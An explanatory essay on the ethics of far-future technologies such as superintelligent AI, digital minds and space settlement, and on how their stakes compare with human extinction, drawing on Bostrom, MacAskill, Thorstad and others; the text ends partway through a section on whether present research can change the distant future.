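# How urgent the ethics of far-future technology is, and why so few researchers study it

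## What is the ethics of far-future technology, and how does it relate to existential risk?

The ethics of far-future technology is the study of moral questions about technology that does not yet exist in the form under discussion, has an uncertain arrival date, and would change the human condition if it arrived. It usually covers artificial intelligence far more capable than people, minds that run on computers, radical alteration of human bodies and characters, manufacturing with atomic precision, and the settlement of space. It is a branch of anticipatory ethics, which studies the ethics of any technology before people build or widely use it.

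"Far-future" technologies are those that seem remote, though they may arrive soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If this is right, legislators could soon face questions that now sound like science fiction.

The ethics of far-future technology partly overlaps with the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and a few outcomes that researchers consider comparably bad. How likely a superintelligent machine is to kill everyone is a question about risk, but whether a person copied onto a computer should have a vote is a moral question that remains open even if nobody's survival is in doubt. Some philosophers hold that moral questions like this one should be treated as urgently as threats of extinction,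 and that hardly anyone works on them.

### Five technologies and a question about each

Superintelligent AI would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the writing about it concerns whether its makers could hold it to the goals they meant to give it. Even if they could, somebody would still have to choose those goals. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a scenario in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, picks its goals, and so shapes the whole world to the group's own peculiar values. Whose values may the builders give such a machine, and who has to agree?

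A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, either an emulated brain or an AI system, and that may have moral standing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if digital minds have moral standing, it seems they should also have political representation. But one vote for each running copy would give most of the power to whichever mind copied itself fastest. It is also unclear what would count as death for a being that can branch into several diverging copies and be restored from a stored file with its memories intact.

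Radical human enhancement means changing healthy people, including their preferences, well beyond the ordinary human range. Suppose a religious believer could alter her own brain so that she would almost never doubt again, and could do the same to her children. Parents already shape what their children believe, but children can give up those beliefs when they grow up. May a parent instill a conviction that the child will never be able to give up? This is a small example of lock-in, where an early decision, value or institution becomes very hard to reverse.

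Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding the motion of reactive molecules. A mature version could make almost any stable structure, including semiconductors, targeted medicines, and microbes that the immune system has little defence against. Bostrom noted that such technology could be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous facilities. Deciding who may own such a machine therefore also means deciding how closely a government may watch its citizens to enforce the rules.

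Space settlement raises the question of who may claim resources beyond Earth. Our planet receives only about two-billionths of the Sun's output, and a country or company that got to the rest first could come to dominate all others. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that it could do so without military action and without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms. The usual objection to conquest, that it robs somebody, would not apply, because nobody would have lost anything they already held. Whether latecomers would still have a complaint is a question for a theory of justice, which engineers cannot settle.

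### Existential risk and its four classes

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly they affect each person, and how probable they are. A risk is global if it affects all of humanity and terminal if its victims die or suffer permanent, crippling damage to their prospects. A genocide is terminal but local. A Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade could be global but endurable, by which Bostrom meant that humanity could recover from it, not that it would be acceptable.

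Existential risks are both global and terminal. In Bostrom's original wording, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later added a value term, "desirable", to the definition. In the now standard version, an existential risk is a risk of humanity's premature extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development.

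He divided these risks into four classes, which he first called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives them plainer names and somewhat different boundaries, but the two sets match closely enough to compare class by class.

| Class | Name in 2002 | What happens | An example from 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bang | Humanity dies out prematurely | Someone releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills |
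| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | People survive but never reach very advanced technology | A world government with mind control and total surveillance halts progress for good |
| Flawed realisation | Shriek | Humanity reaches very advanced technology but uses it in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | One mind, transferred from a brain to a computer, enhances itself past everyone else and remakes the world to suit itself |
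| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Humanity reaches very advanced technology with good prospects, then loses them for ever | A race to colonise space rewards those who spend everything on sending out more colonisers |

An observer could find out whether extinction had happened just by looking for survivors. (Whether extinction is *bad* is another matter, and Bostrom conceded that the class assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.) Permanent stagnation is also largely a matter of fact, since civilisation either gets past a certain level of technology or does not. But an observer could not identify a flawed realisation by inspecting a future society unless they already had a view about what would have been worth achieving. Bostrom said as much about shrieks, noting that nobody can tell which scenarios belong in that class without knowing what is desirable.

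Bostrom also gave an example of how whether an outcome counts as an existential disaster can depend on what makes a future desirable. Many people alive today very much want not to die. If a large part of what makes an advanced future desirable is that as many of them as possible live to see it, then a smooth, peaceful transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then. Under a different assumption, the same transition would be a triumph. Bostrom left the dispute unresolved.

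In another possible future, vast numbers of contented people spend their lives in simulated worlds that they take for real. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) observes that ethical theories disagree about deception. According to some, knowledge matters only so far as it makes lives go better, while according to others, living in ignorance is bad in itself. The simulated future would be a success on the first view but could well be a flawed realisation on the second. The theories surveyed in the paper also disagree about whether to count total or average welfare, how much weight to give suffering against happiness, and whether animals and wild nature matter in their own right, and each disagreement affects which futures count as successes.

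The same goes for subsequent ruination. In Bostrom's whimpers, the things "we" value eventually disappear or survive only to a minuscule degree. But people who had slowly evolved to care about other things might see the change as progress, and calling it ruin means judging them by present standards. Doing so may be right, but it requires an ethical argument.

The hard cases may be rare. Bostrom thought that some scenarios would be shrieks on most reasonable readings of "desirable", and the self-enhancing tyrant in the table is surely one of them. But a risk analyst who wants to know whether the simulated future belongs on the list of dangers must still take a position in moral philosophy first.

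### How the study began

People have imagined human extinction as a natural event since the early nineteenth century. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the idea from Byron and Mary Shelley to the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons after 1945, but they date the emergence of a unified field to the 2000s. Bostrom's 2002 paper brought the various threats under one definition and remarked on how little systematic work existed. It was expanded from a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering (Bostrom, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*). In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially for three years. Its first major project was about the ethics of human enhancement, and according to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, its early interests settled on technologies that could change the human condition,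 catastrophic risks, and methods for thinking about both. Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. By then support was growing from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with it came longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford institute's broadest line of work was macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects.

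The same institutions therefore came to study both the moral questions and the risks, and researchers could move easily between them. But the two subjects lead to different priorities. Baum and colleagues describe five possible priorities for someone who values all welfare equally, whenever it occurs (a view they adopt only for illustration, and which some of them reject). Such a person might try to prevent extinction, prevent lesser catastrophes that would permanently end advanced civilisation, hasten technological breakthroughs and ensure that they improve welfare, or do the same for space settlement. If she concluded that nobody can steer the distant future, she might instead focus on present welfare. Baum and colleagues report that most research on the long term has backed one of the two kinds of prevention. The ethics of far-future technology is mainly about ensuring that breakthroughs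 and space settlement improve welfare. It need not favour hastening them, since a person can want a technology to go well without wanting it sooner.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse's concept of a "grand challenge" covers both prevention and improvement. They call a development a grand challenge if its handling significantly changes the expected value of the future. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By "significantly" they mean by at least one thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone has perfectly moral motives and works together for the best outcome.

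In a made-up example, extinction has a value of 0 and that ideal civilisation a value of 1,000, so a development is a grand challenge if decisions about it can change the expected value by at least 1 point. If humanity survives, the future is worth 400 on average. A decision that lowers the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point therefore adds 1 point, just enough to meet the threshold. Another technology could let a totalitarian regime seize 1 per cent of all resources for ever. If value rises in proportion to resources, and the regime wastes its share, the seizure would reduce the future's value by 4 points. A decision that makes the seizure 25 percentage points less likely therefore also adds 1 point.

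The seizure, one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own examples, shows one way their concept is broader than existential risk, since the loss need not be drastic. They name two other ways. First, a grand challenge depends on probabilities. Existential risk, in the definition they quote from the philosopher Toby Ord, is about the destruction of humanity's long-term *potential*, which depends on what remains possible. Under a stable global tyranny, a successful revolution might stay possible but very unlikely. Humanity would then have kept its potential but lost most of its expected value, so the tyranny would count as a grand challenge. Second, the concept does not presuppose that the distant future matters. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

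Not every existential risk is a grand challenge, even though grand challenges are the broader category. An asteroid strike, for example, is an existential risk that falls well short of the threshold over a single century. According to Bostrom, bodies a kilometre or more across strike the Earth about once every half a million years, which makes the chance in any one century about 1 in 5,000. Even if every such impact killed everyone, which is unlikely at the smaller sizes, and even if a defence programme could stop them all, a century of protection would gain less than a tenth of a point on the scale above.

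The threshold also depends on how good the future is likely to be. If the average future were worth 2 points instead of 400, a decision would have to change the chance of extinction by 50 percentage points to qualify. The whole scale assumes what MacAskill and Moorhouse call the correct value function or, if none exists, the one that people would prefer on reflection. Neither can be measured directly, so any actual ranking of challenges will rest on contestable moral judgements, as Bostrom's "desirable" does. The figure of one in a thousand is best taken as an indication of how much counts as "big".

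### Three claims inside "urgent"

People who call these questions urgent tend to conflate three claims: that much is at stake, that the work must be done soon, and that one more researcher would add a lot. A person could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

Bostrom's list of whimpers, for example, includes conquest by a hostile alien civilisation in the distant future. The stakes are very high, but he thought it safe to leave the problem to later generations because nobody can do anything about it now. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, use "urgent" mainly to refer to timing. They argue that an intelligence explosion, if it comes soon, would turn distant problems into near ones, so this part of their case is only as strong as the forecast that one will come soon.

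The claim about one more researcher is also separate, and depends partly on whether research can change the outcome at all and partly on neglectedness, meaning how little effort already goes to a problem. Effort is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. The thousandth FTE on a question will normally add less than the tenth, but even the tenth adds nothing if the question has no answer that anyone could use. Sandberg recalls that staff at the Future of Humanity Institute recognised early on that they might do best to leave many worthy topics to others or to the future, and to work where their own marginal benefit was greatest. The institute eventually shifted its attention away from human enhancement for this reason. By about 2010, academic and public interest in the ethics of enhancement was still strong, but enhancement's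 likely impact over the following years looked minor next to AI and catastrophic risk.

The three claims have to be tested one at a time, because evidence for one doesn't support the others. The stakes come first because, if it made little difference how humanity handled digital minds or the resources of space, nobody would need to ask how soon the work must be done or how many people are doing it.

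## Why might the stakes be as large as those of extinction?

Comparing a badly handled technology with human extinction requires some estimate of how bad extinction would be. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the last one per cent of deaths would make a bigger difference than the first 99 per cent, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on for a very long time.

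### Bostrom's calculation

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated how many of those descendants there could be. He adopted Parfit's assumption that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and added that it could sustainably support at least a billion people at a time. Together these give at least 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Extinction today would prevent nearly all of them. If a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and the values of separate lives add up, then the loss from extinction is the value of at least 10¹⁶ lives.

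The next step brings in probability. Suppose a policy makes existential catastrophe less likely by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so the policy lowers the probability by 10⁻⁸, and its expected value is

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

On Bostrom's cautious estimate, which left out space settlement and digital minds, a reduction in existential risk too small for anyone to detect would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people. With both included, his lower bound on what humanity could achieve rose to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and he pointed out that even a 1 per cent chance of that figure being right would outweigh everything else in the calculation. He concluded that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.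 He named this rule maxipok.

Critics have disputed all four assumptions behind the calculation. The first two are that people who may never exist count, and that more good lives make a future proportionally better. The others are that humanity would live out most of those billion years if it got through the present danger, and that a very small chance of a very large gain deserves its full weight.

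### How survivors could lose nearly as much

Bostrom counts a future as a flawed realisation only if its flaw is both "dismal", meaning that the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediable", meaning that nobody can feasibly put it right later. If such a future kept 1 per cent of the value of those 10¹⁶ lives, it would lose 99 per cent of what extinction would have lost, even if its people were numerous, rich and safe.

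One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which machines replace human beings and go on building and inventing, but have no conscious experience. For anyone who thinks that value requires a conscious subject, this would be as bad as extinction. A future might even be worse than extinction if most of its inhabitants were digital minds that suffered throughout their working lives.

So a flawed realisation loses nearly as much as extinction by definition, because the definition measures each future against the best one available. If 10¹⁴ people live free and comfortable lives over the next ten million years or so, where 10¹⁶ could have lived, that future is worth 1 per cent of the best one and extinction is worth nothing. By this measure, the two are almost equally bad. Most people would find this absurd. A hundred trillion good lives seem a great deal better than none, and the loss of the other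 lives seems to matter less.

Someone could defend the common reaction by arguing that value has diminishing returns, so that the second galaxy of happy people adds less than the first. A fairly good future would then already have most of the possible value, and only futures that were bad in themselves would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. A defender of Bostrom can answer that the ten-billionth person's happiness is just as real to her as the first person's was to him. This disagreement about how value adds up recurs in nearly every estimate below.

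### Splitting the future into survival and quality

The fullest attempt to compare the two kinds of loss is a set of essays from Forethought, a research organisation. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes "Surviving", the chance that humanity avoids a near-worthless future, from "Flourishing", the value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

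MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a quality of 10 per cent, figures he describes as close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival without changing quality would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfecting quality without changing the risk would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. The loss from poor quality is therefore 36 times the loss from non-survival, as MacAskill says. Raising quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

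These gains do not add up to the whole shortfall. The future is worth 0.08, and removing the extinction risk and solving the problem of quality would separately add a total of 0.74. The remaining 0.18 is gained only if both are done. Removing the risk adds so little on its own because the example assumes that the future it saves is mediocre. If the problem of quality were already solved, removing the risk would add 0.2, ten times as much. Work on quality therefore makes work on survival more valuable, and the ratio of 36 is a poor reason to give up on either.

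If S is the chance of survival and F is quality, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by (1 − S)F, which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F.

| Chance of survival | Quality if humanity survives | Loss from poor quality | Loss from non-survival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.325 | 0.175 | 1.9 |
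| 20% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

The first four rows use the essays' own inputs, and the last three apply the formula to other opinions. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), a supplement to the series, gives a preferred figure of about 100. Someone pessimistic about survival can still accept the argument. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill noted that with quality at 10 per cent, he only needs the risk this century to be below 90 per cent, though he added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. But someone who is optimistic about quality, perhaps because she believes in diminishing returns, cannot accept it. If she puts quality at 90 per cent, extinction is the larger problem.

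MacAskill gets his low figure from the gap between what people wish for and what may be feasible. Asked for a utopia, most people describe a society like their own with its worst faults removed and plenty of what they already want. He thinks the best feasible futures could exceed that utopia by far more than the utopia exceeds the present. If he is right, people could be delighted with their civilisation even if it were only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible future. But nobody has seen that best future, so a reader who doubts it could be so good cannot settle the question by observation.

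The ratio also depends on which futures count as survival. Forethought counts a future as lost if something before 2100 all but guarantees that its value will stay within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A future worth 1 per cent therefore counts as survival, although it would fit Bostrom's definition of a flawed realisation. Suppose that, of the futures in which humanity survives, one in eleven is perfect and the other ten are worth 1 per cent each. Their average quality is 10 per cent, and the ratio is 36. If we reclassify the 1 per cent futures as existential catastrophes, without changing our beliefs about what will happen, the chance of survival drops to about 7 per cent, average quality rises to 100 per cent, and the problem of poor quality disappears.

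In that example, every future is either superb or nearly worthless. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that maxipok depends on the world being like this, and rejects the assumption because the values, institutions and distribution of power that become locked in could leave the future anywhere along the scale. If a 30 per cent future and a 60 per cent future are both likely, moving from the first to the second is worth a great deal, even though it prevents no existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same work, replied that maxipok may still be a valuable rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom presented it, even if it is false as a strict principle.

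Another part of the argument is that a world that had to be rescued from catastrophe was probably badly run, and so is less likely to go on to great things. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average quality is 10 per cent. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so someone who learns that her work prevented one should be 95 per cent sure that she lives there. The future she saved has an expected quality of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the average.

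The numbers are invented, and the correlation could run the other way. For example, if software can become enormously more efficient, dangerous AI may arrive sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also do more good with each computer. Forethought thinks the first effect is stronger but calls the matter debatable. Its researchers also consider extinction less of a loss because another species or an alien civilisation might eventually use the same resources. They think it more likely than not that some other animal on Earth would develop a civilisation if humans died out, which is a bold claim given that only one species is known to have done so.

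A larger problem may be much harder to solve, so these figures don't show which problem a person should work on. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view. Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel. Taken literally, the difference in scale would then make quality a hundred times the priority that survival is. MacAskill and his colleagues claim only that the two priorities are roughly comparable, which suggests that they have limited trust in the multiplication.

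### If people who may never exist do not count

Both Bostrom and MacAskill treat the absence of a happy person as a loss. Many philosophers question whether it could be a loss for anyone. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody who exists, or who will exist whatever we choose. Extinction would still be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would not count, because people who never come into existence miss nothing.

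On person-affecting views, eight billion deaths are still a strong reason to prevent extinction. The United States government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per statistical life, so Forethought calculates that removing a 0.1 per cent chance that every American dies should be worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. But this argument supports work on extinction much more strongly than work on far-future technology, because no one alive today dies if someone wastes the resources of a distant galaxy. Person-affecting views therefore imply that the stakes of the two problems differ, although they are comparable in Bostrom's arithmetic.

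The gap is narrower for futures that contain suffering. A happy person who is never born may have no complaint about not existing, but a miserable digital mind would exist and would have a complaint about its misery. Most people also think that a couple who knew their child would live in constant agony had a reason not to conceive it. If possible misery counts against creating someone but possible happiness doesn't count in favour, some flawed realisations would be worse than extinction, while a pleasant but small future would be neither good nor bad.

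Parfit's non-identity problem complicates the matter. Large choices about technology change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who inherit a bad future would not have existed under a better policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy that led to that future was not worse *for them*. Person-affecting theorists have to say either that nobody was wronged or that a person can have a complaint without being worse off than she would otherwise have been. Few people can believe the first answer about a government that knowingly leaves its citizens' descendants in servitude. The second is more attractive, and it makes justice among future people matter without requiring that there be as many of them as possible.

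A reader unsure which theory is right might give each some weight. Someone 90 per cent confident in a person-affecting view could still value Bostrom's policy at ten million lives because of the remaining 10 per cent. This assumes that one can measure value under rival theories in the same units, which is contested. Weighting theories this way also means that the one assigning the largest values decides almost every case.

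### Grounds that need no sum of lives

Bostrom also drew on an argument that does not depend on adding up future value. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 proposed to base this part of ethics on "a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project". Adams meant a network of overlapping projects that people share across generations, including the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society, and the hope that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren. People who take part in such projects have reason to want them to continue, much as they have reason to care about how their lives go as a whole, not only about the pleasure of each day.

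Extinction would end the project, but so might a future in which billions of people lived contentedly but had lost all curiosity about the world, or one in which a single ruler had decided what everybody would think from then on. Adams's reason for concern therefore applies to many flawed realisations, though not to all of them, since science, art and family life could continue for a very long time on one planet. Staying on Earth would forfeit nearly everything humanity could achieve on Bostrom's count, but might forfeit very little on Adams's view.

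Bostrom also suggested that the living may have duties as custodians. Earlier generations built up languages, laws and sciences that they could not finish, and those who inherit them arguably ought to pass them on. But past people also wanted things we have rightly abandoned, such as the spread of their empires, so a duty to the dead cannot require us to do whatever they wanted. More plausibly, it requires us not to destroy what they left before later people can judge what is worth keeping.

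That modest version is close to the argument from moral uncertainty. If we do not know what would make a future excellent, we have reason to leave our successors able to work it out and act on it. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can steer itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have very low existential risk, many moral outlooks, and careful procedures for major decisions. Extinction would remove every option, and a permanent tyranny or an early, unalterable division of the solar system would remove most of them, so the reason to avoid extinction is also a reason to avoid the other two.

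An advantage of the argument for keeping options open is that people who disagree about population ethics can all accept it. A total utilitarian and someone who cares mainly about justice can each hope that further reflection will favour their side. A person already certain of her values gains less from open options, and may see them as a chance for others to get things wrong. Delay may also do harm. For example, a society that puts off deciding the status of digital minds may be wronging them while it waits.

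All three grounds support the view that some flawed realisations are as serious as extinction, but none of them provides a numerical estimate. Most of the criticism below therefore doesn't apply to them, but they also cannot show that an extra hour or dollar should go to the distant future rather than to treating malaria.

### What a constant risk does to the sum

The most damaging criticism of Bostrom's figure comes from David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023). Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that all future lives count and that people should follow expected value, but he disputes the assumption that humanity would survive for a billion years once it got past the present danger.

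Let each century of human existence have value v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, through two (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

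Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of getting through rises by fr. Those who get through have gained this century, worth v, and have ahead of them a future that looks exactly like the one we faced at the start, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

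The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty centuries, which is also a gain of half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value, because the next century's risk remains.

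The effect is drastic in Bostrom's own example, which assumes 10⁹ lives per century. With a 20 per cent risk in each century, the future that survival secures is worth 5 × 10⁹ lives, so reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives, whereas Bostrom's figure was a hundred million. Saving 50 lives is well worth doing, but many ordinary charities could compete with that.

If later centuries are better than this one, reducing the risk to humanity is worth more, but its value becomes astronomical only when the risk per century is small. Thorstad finds that if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if humans settled space at a steady speed in all directions, the cut is worth 60.5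 centuries. With a risk of 0.2 per cent, square growth makes the same proportional cut worth 49,950 centuries. People who call reducing the risk overwhelmingly important tend to think the risk is high, but in these models a higher risk makes the same proportional cut less valuable.

The standard reply is that risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad calculates that if the dangerous period lasts N centuries, the value of cutting this century's risk gains an extra term, fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ times the value of the safe future. The table gives his results for a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

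| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the safety afterwards has to be nearly complete. Thorstad compares two patients who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

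Thorstad doubts that anybody has shown that existential risk will fall sharply within a few centuries. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains why wisdom should cut the risk a thousandfold in that time. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in the model danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that the model assumes societies spend optimally. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but an engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach them. Ord puts existential risk over the next century at one in six, and all natural risks at about one in ten thousand.

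Thorstad set aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, as too large for his paper. His critics think this is the strongest part of the case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* urges readers to give real credence to a state in which extinction risk per century is about zero, and gives very advanced AI as one way to reach it. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put either a very high or a very low probability on humanity lasting a billion years. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* observed that even the lowest risk in Thorstad's table, one in ten thousand per century, makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible. The commenter found that absurd, but a lower risk would still need an explanation of what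 could sustain it for a hundred million consecutive centuries.

Thorstad's criticism affects the estimated value of quality and survival more than the comparison between them. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20 per cent per century and quality is 10 per cent, as in MacAskill's example, abolishing this century's risk gains one century at present quality. Making every century ten times as good raises the value of the future from four such centuries to forty, a gain of 36. The ratio of 36 to 1 is the same as before. Thorstad expects his models to lower the value of other long-term efforts too, and they do, since an improvement is worth less if the future it improves is short. But they lower the value of survival and of improvement together, so the stakes of a flawed future could match those of extinction even if neither was astronomical. This holds only if the improvement lasts, and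 whether anyone can bring about a lasting improvement is a separate question.

### Small chances of vast value

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that Thorstad concludes too much from a lack of proof. Suppose a reader gives the time of perils hypothesis only a 1 per cent chance of being true. If the future might be worth an enormous amount under that hypothesis, 1 per cent of that amount is still enormous, and the low-stakes models that share the other 99 per cent hardly change the expected value. To rule out high stakes, a critic would have to show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

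The formula above shows how unlikely that is. If two dangerous centuries, each with a 20 per cent risk, are followed by ten million centuries of virtually perfect safety (roughly Bostrom's billion years), a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth about 160,000 centuries. At a 1 per cent credence, this story contributes 1,600 centuries to the cut's expected value, compared with 0.1 from the constant-risk model. The two contributions are equal at a credence of about one in 1.6 million. Chappell's reply works at credences above that, and the story can be ignored at credences well below it.

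Thorstad answered him in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025). He pointed out that the versions of the story with the largest stakes combine several strong claims: risk is now 10 or 20 per cent a century, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone can invent a high-stakes hypothesis, for example that everybody in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and Thorstad would put the probability of that one below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

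In a comment on the post, Chappell replied that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad's original paper had argued only that the evidence was inconclusive. He seems right on both counts. Inconclusive evidence for a hypothesis does not make its probability negligible, and there are reasons to expect a civilisation to get better at managing its own inventions. But Thorstad is right that a probability of 1 per cent needs an argument as much as one of 10⁻¹⁵ does. A more modest story, with a million years of safety, is easier to believe but worth only about 160 centuries, so an optimist who adopts it loses most of the orders of magnitude in her estimate.

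Even if people agree on the probabilities, it is unclear that one should always choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a 10⁻²⁰ chance of bringing about 10³⁰ happy lives. The gamble has an expected value of ten billion lives, but most people would save the thousand. Philosophers call the policy of always taking such gambles fanaticism. One way to avoid it is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad mentions thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and, more recently, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton.

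Someone who ignores every risk below a threshold of one in a million could ignore ten thousand risks just under it, although together they come to about 1 per cent. The chances at issue may also be too large for such a threshold to exclude. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that there are tractable ways to influence the far future, with existential risk as their main example. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, they propose that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. People are not considered fanatical for wearing bicycle helmets on a 35-mile ride, where the risk is about one in a million.

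Thorstad grants that this answer has some force when the uncertainty is ordinary and empirical. But he objects that the case for the far future relies on small probabilities repeatedly, in its claims about the time of perils, the size of future populations, the right theory of value and the right theory of choice. If three independent claims each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, Greaves and MacAskill's one in 100,000 becomes one in a hundred billion, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

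The objection about small probabilities applies differently to work on the quality of the future. MacAskill's figures imply that the future will probably fall far short of how good it could be. The small probability is the chance that one researcher or institute changes that outcome.

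## Can research done today change a future that distant?

A philosopher who works out how people should treat digital minds changes nothing unless someone with power adopts her conclusion because of her work. The resulting law or custom must then last until digital minds exist, and it must help them when they do.

Suppose that a research programme has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a usable result. If it does, there is a 5 per cent chance that decision-makers adopt the result when they would otherwise have done something else, and then a 5 per cent chance that their decision lasts. The final link works differently, because a lasting decision can do harm. If it is 60 per cent likely to do good and 40 per cent likely to do equal harm, only the difference of 20 points counts in its favour. The product is

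0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.0001,

so the programme is worth one ten-thousandth of a certain success. These numbers are invented, and other people would choose different ones.

| Link | Optimist | Middle view | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reaches a usable result | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Decision-makers adopt it because of the research | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| The decision lasts | 30% | 5% | 0.1% |
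| Chance of good minus chance of equal harm | 80 points | 20 points | 4 points |
| Product | 0.036 | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 |

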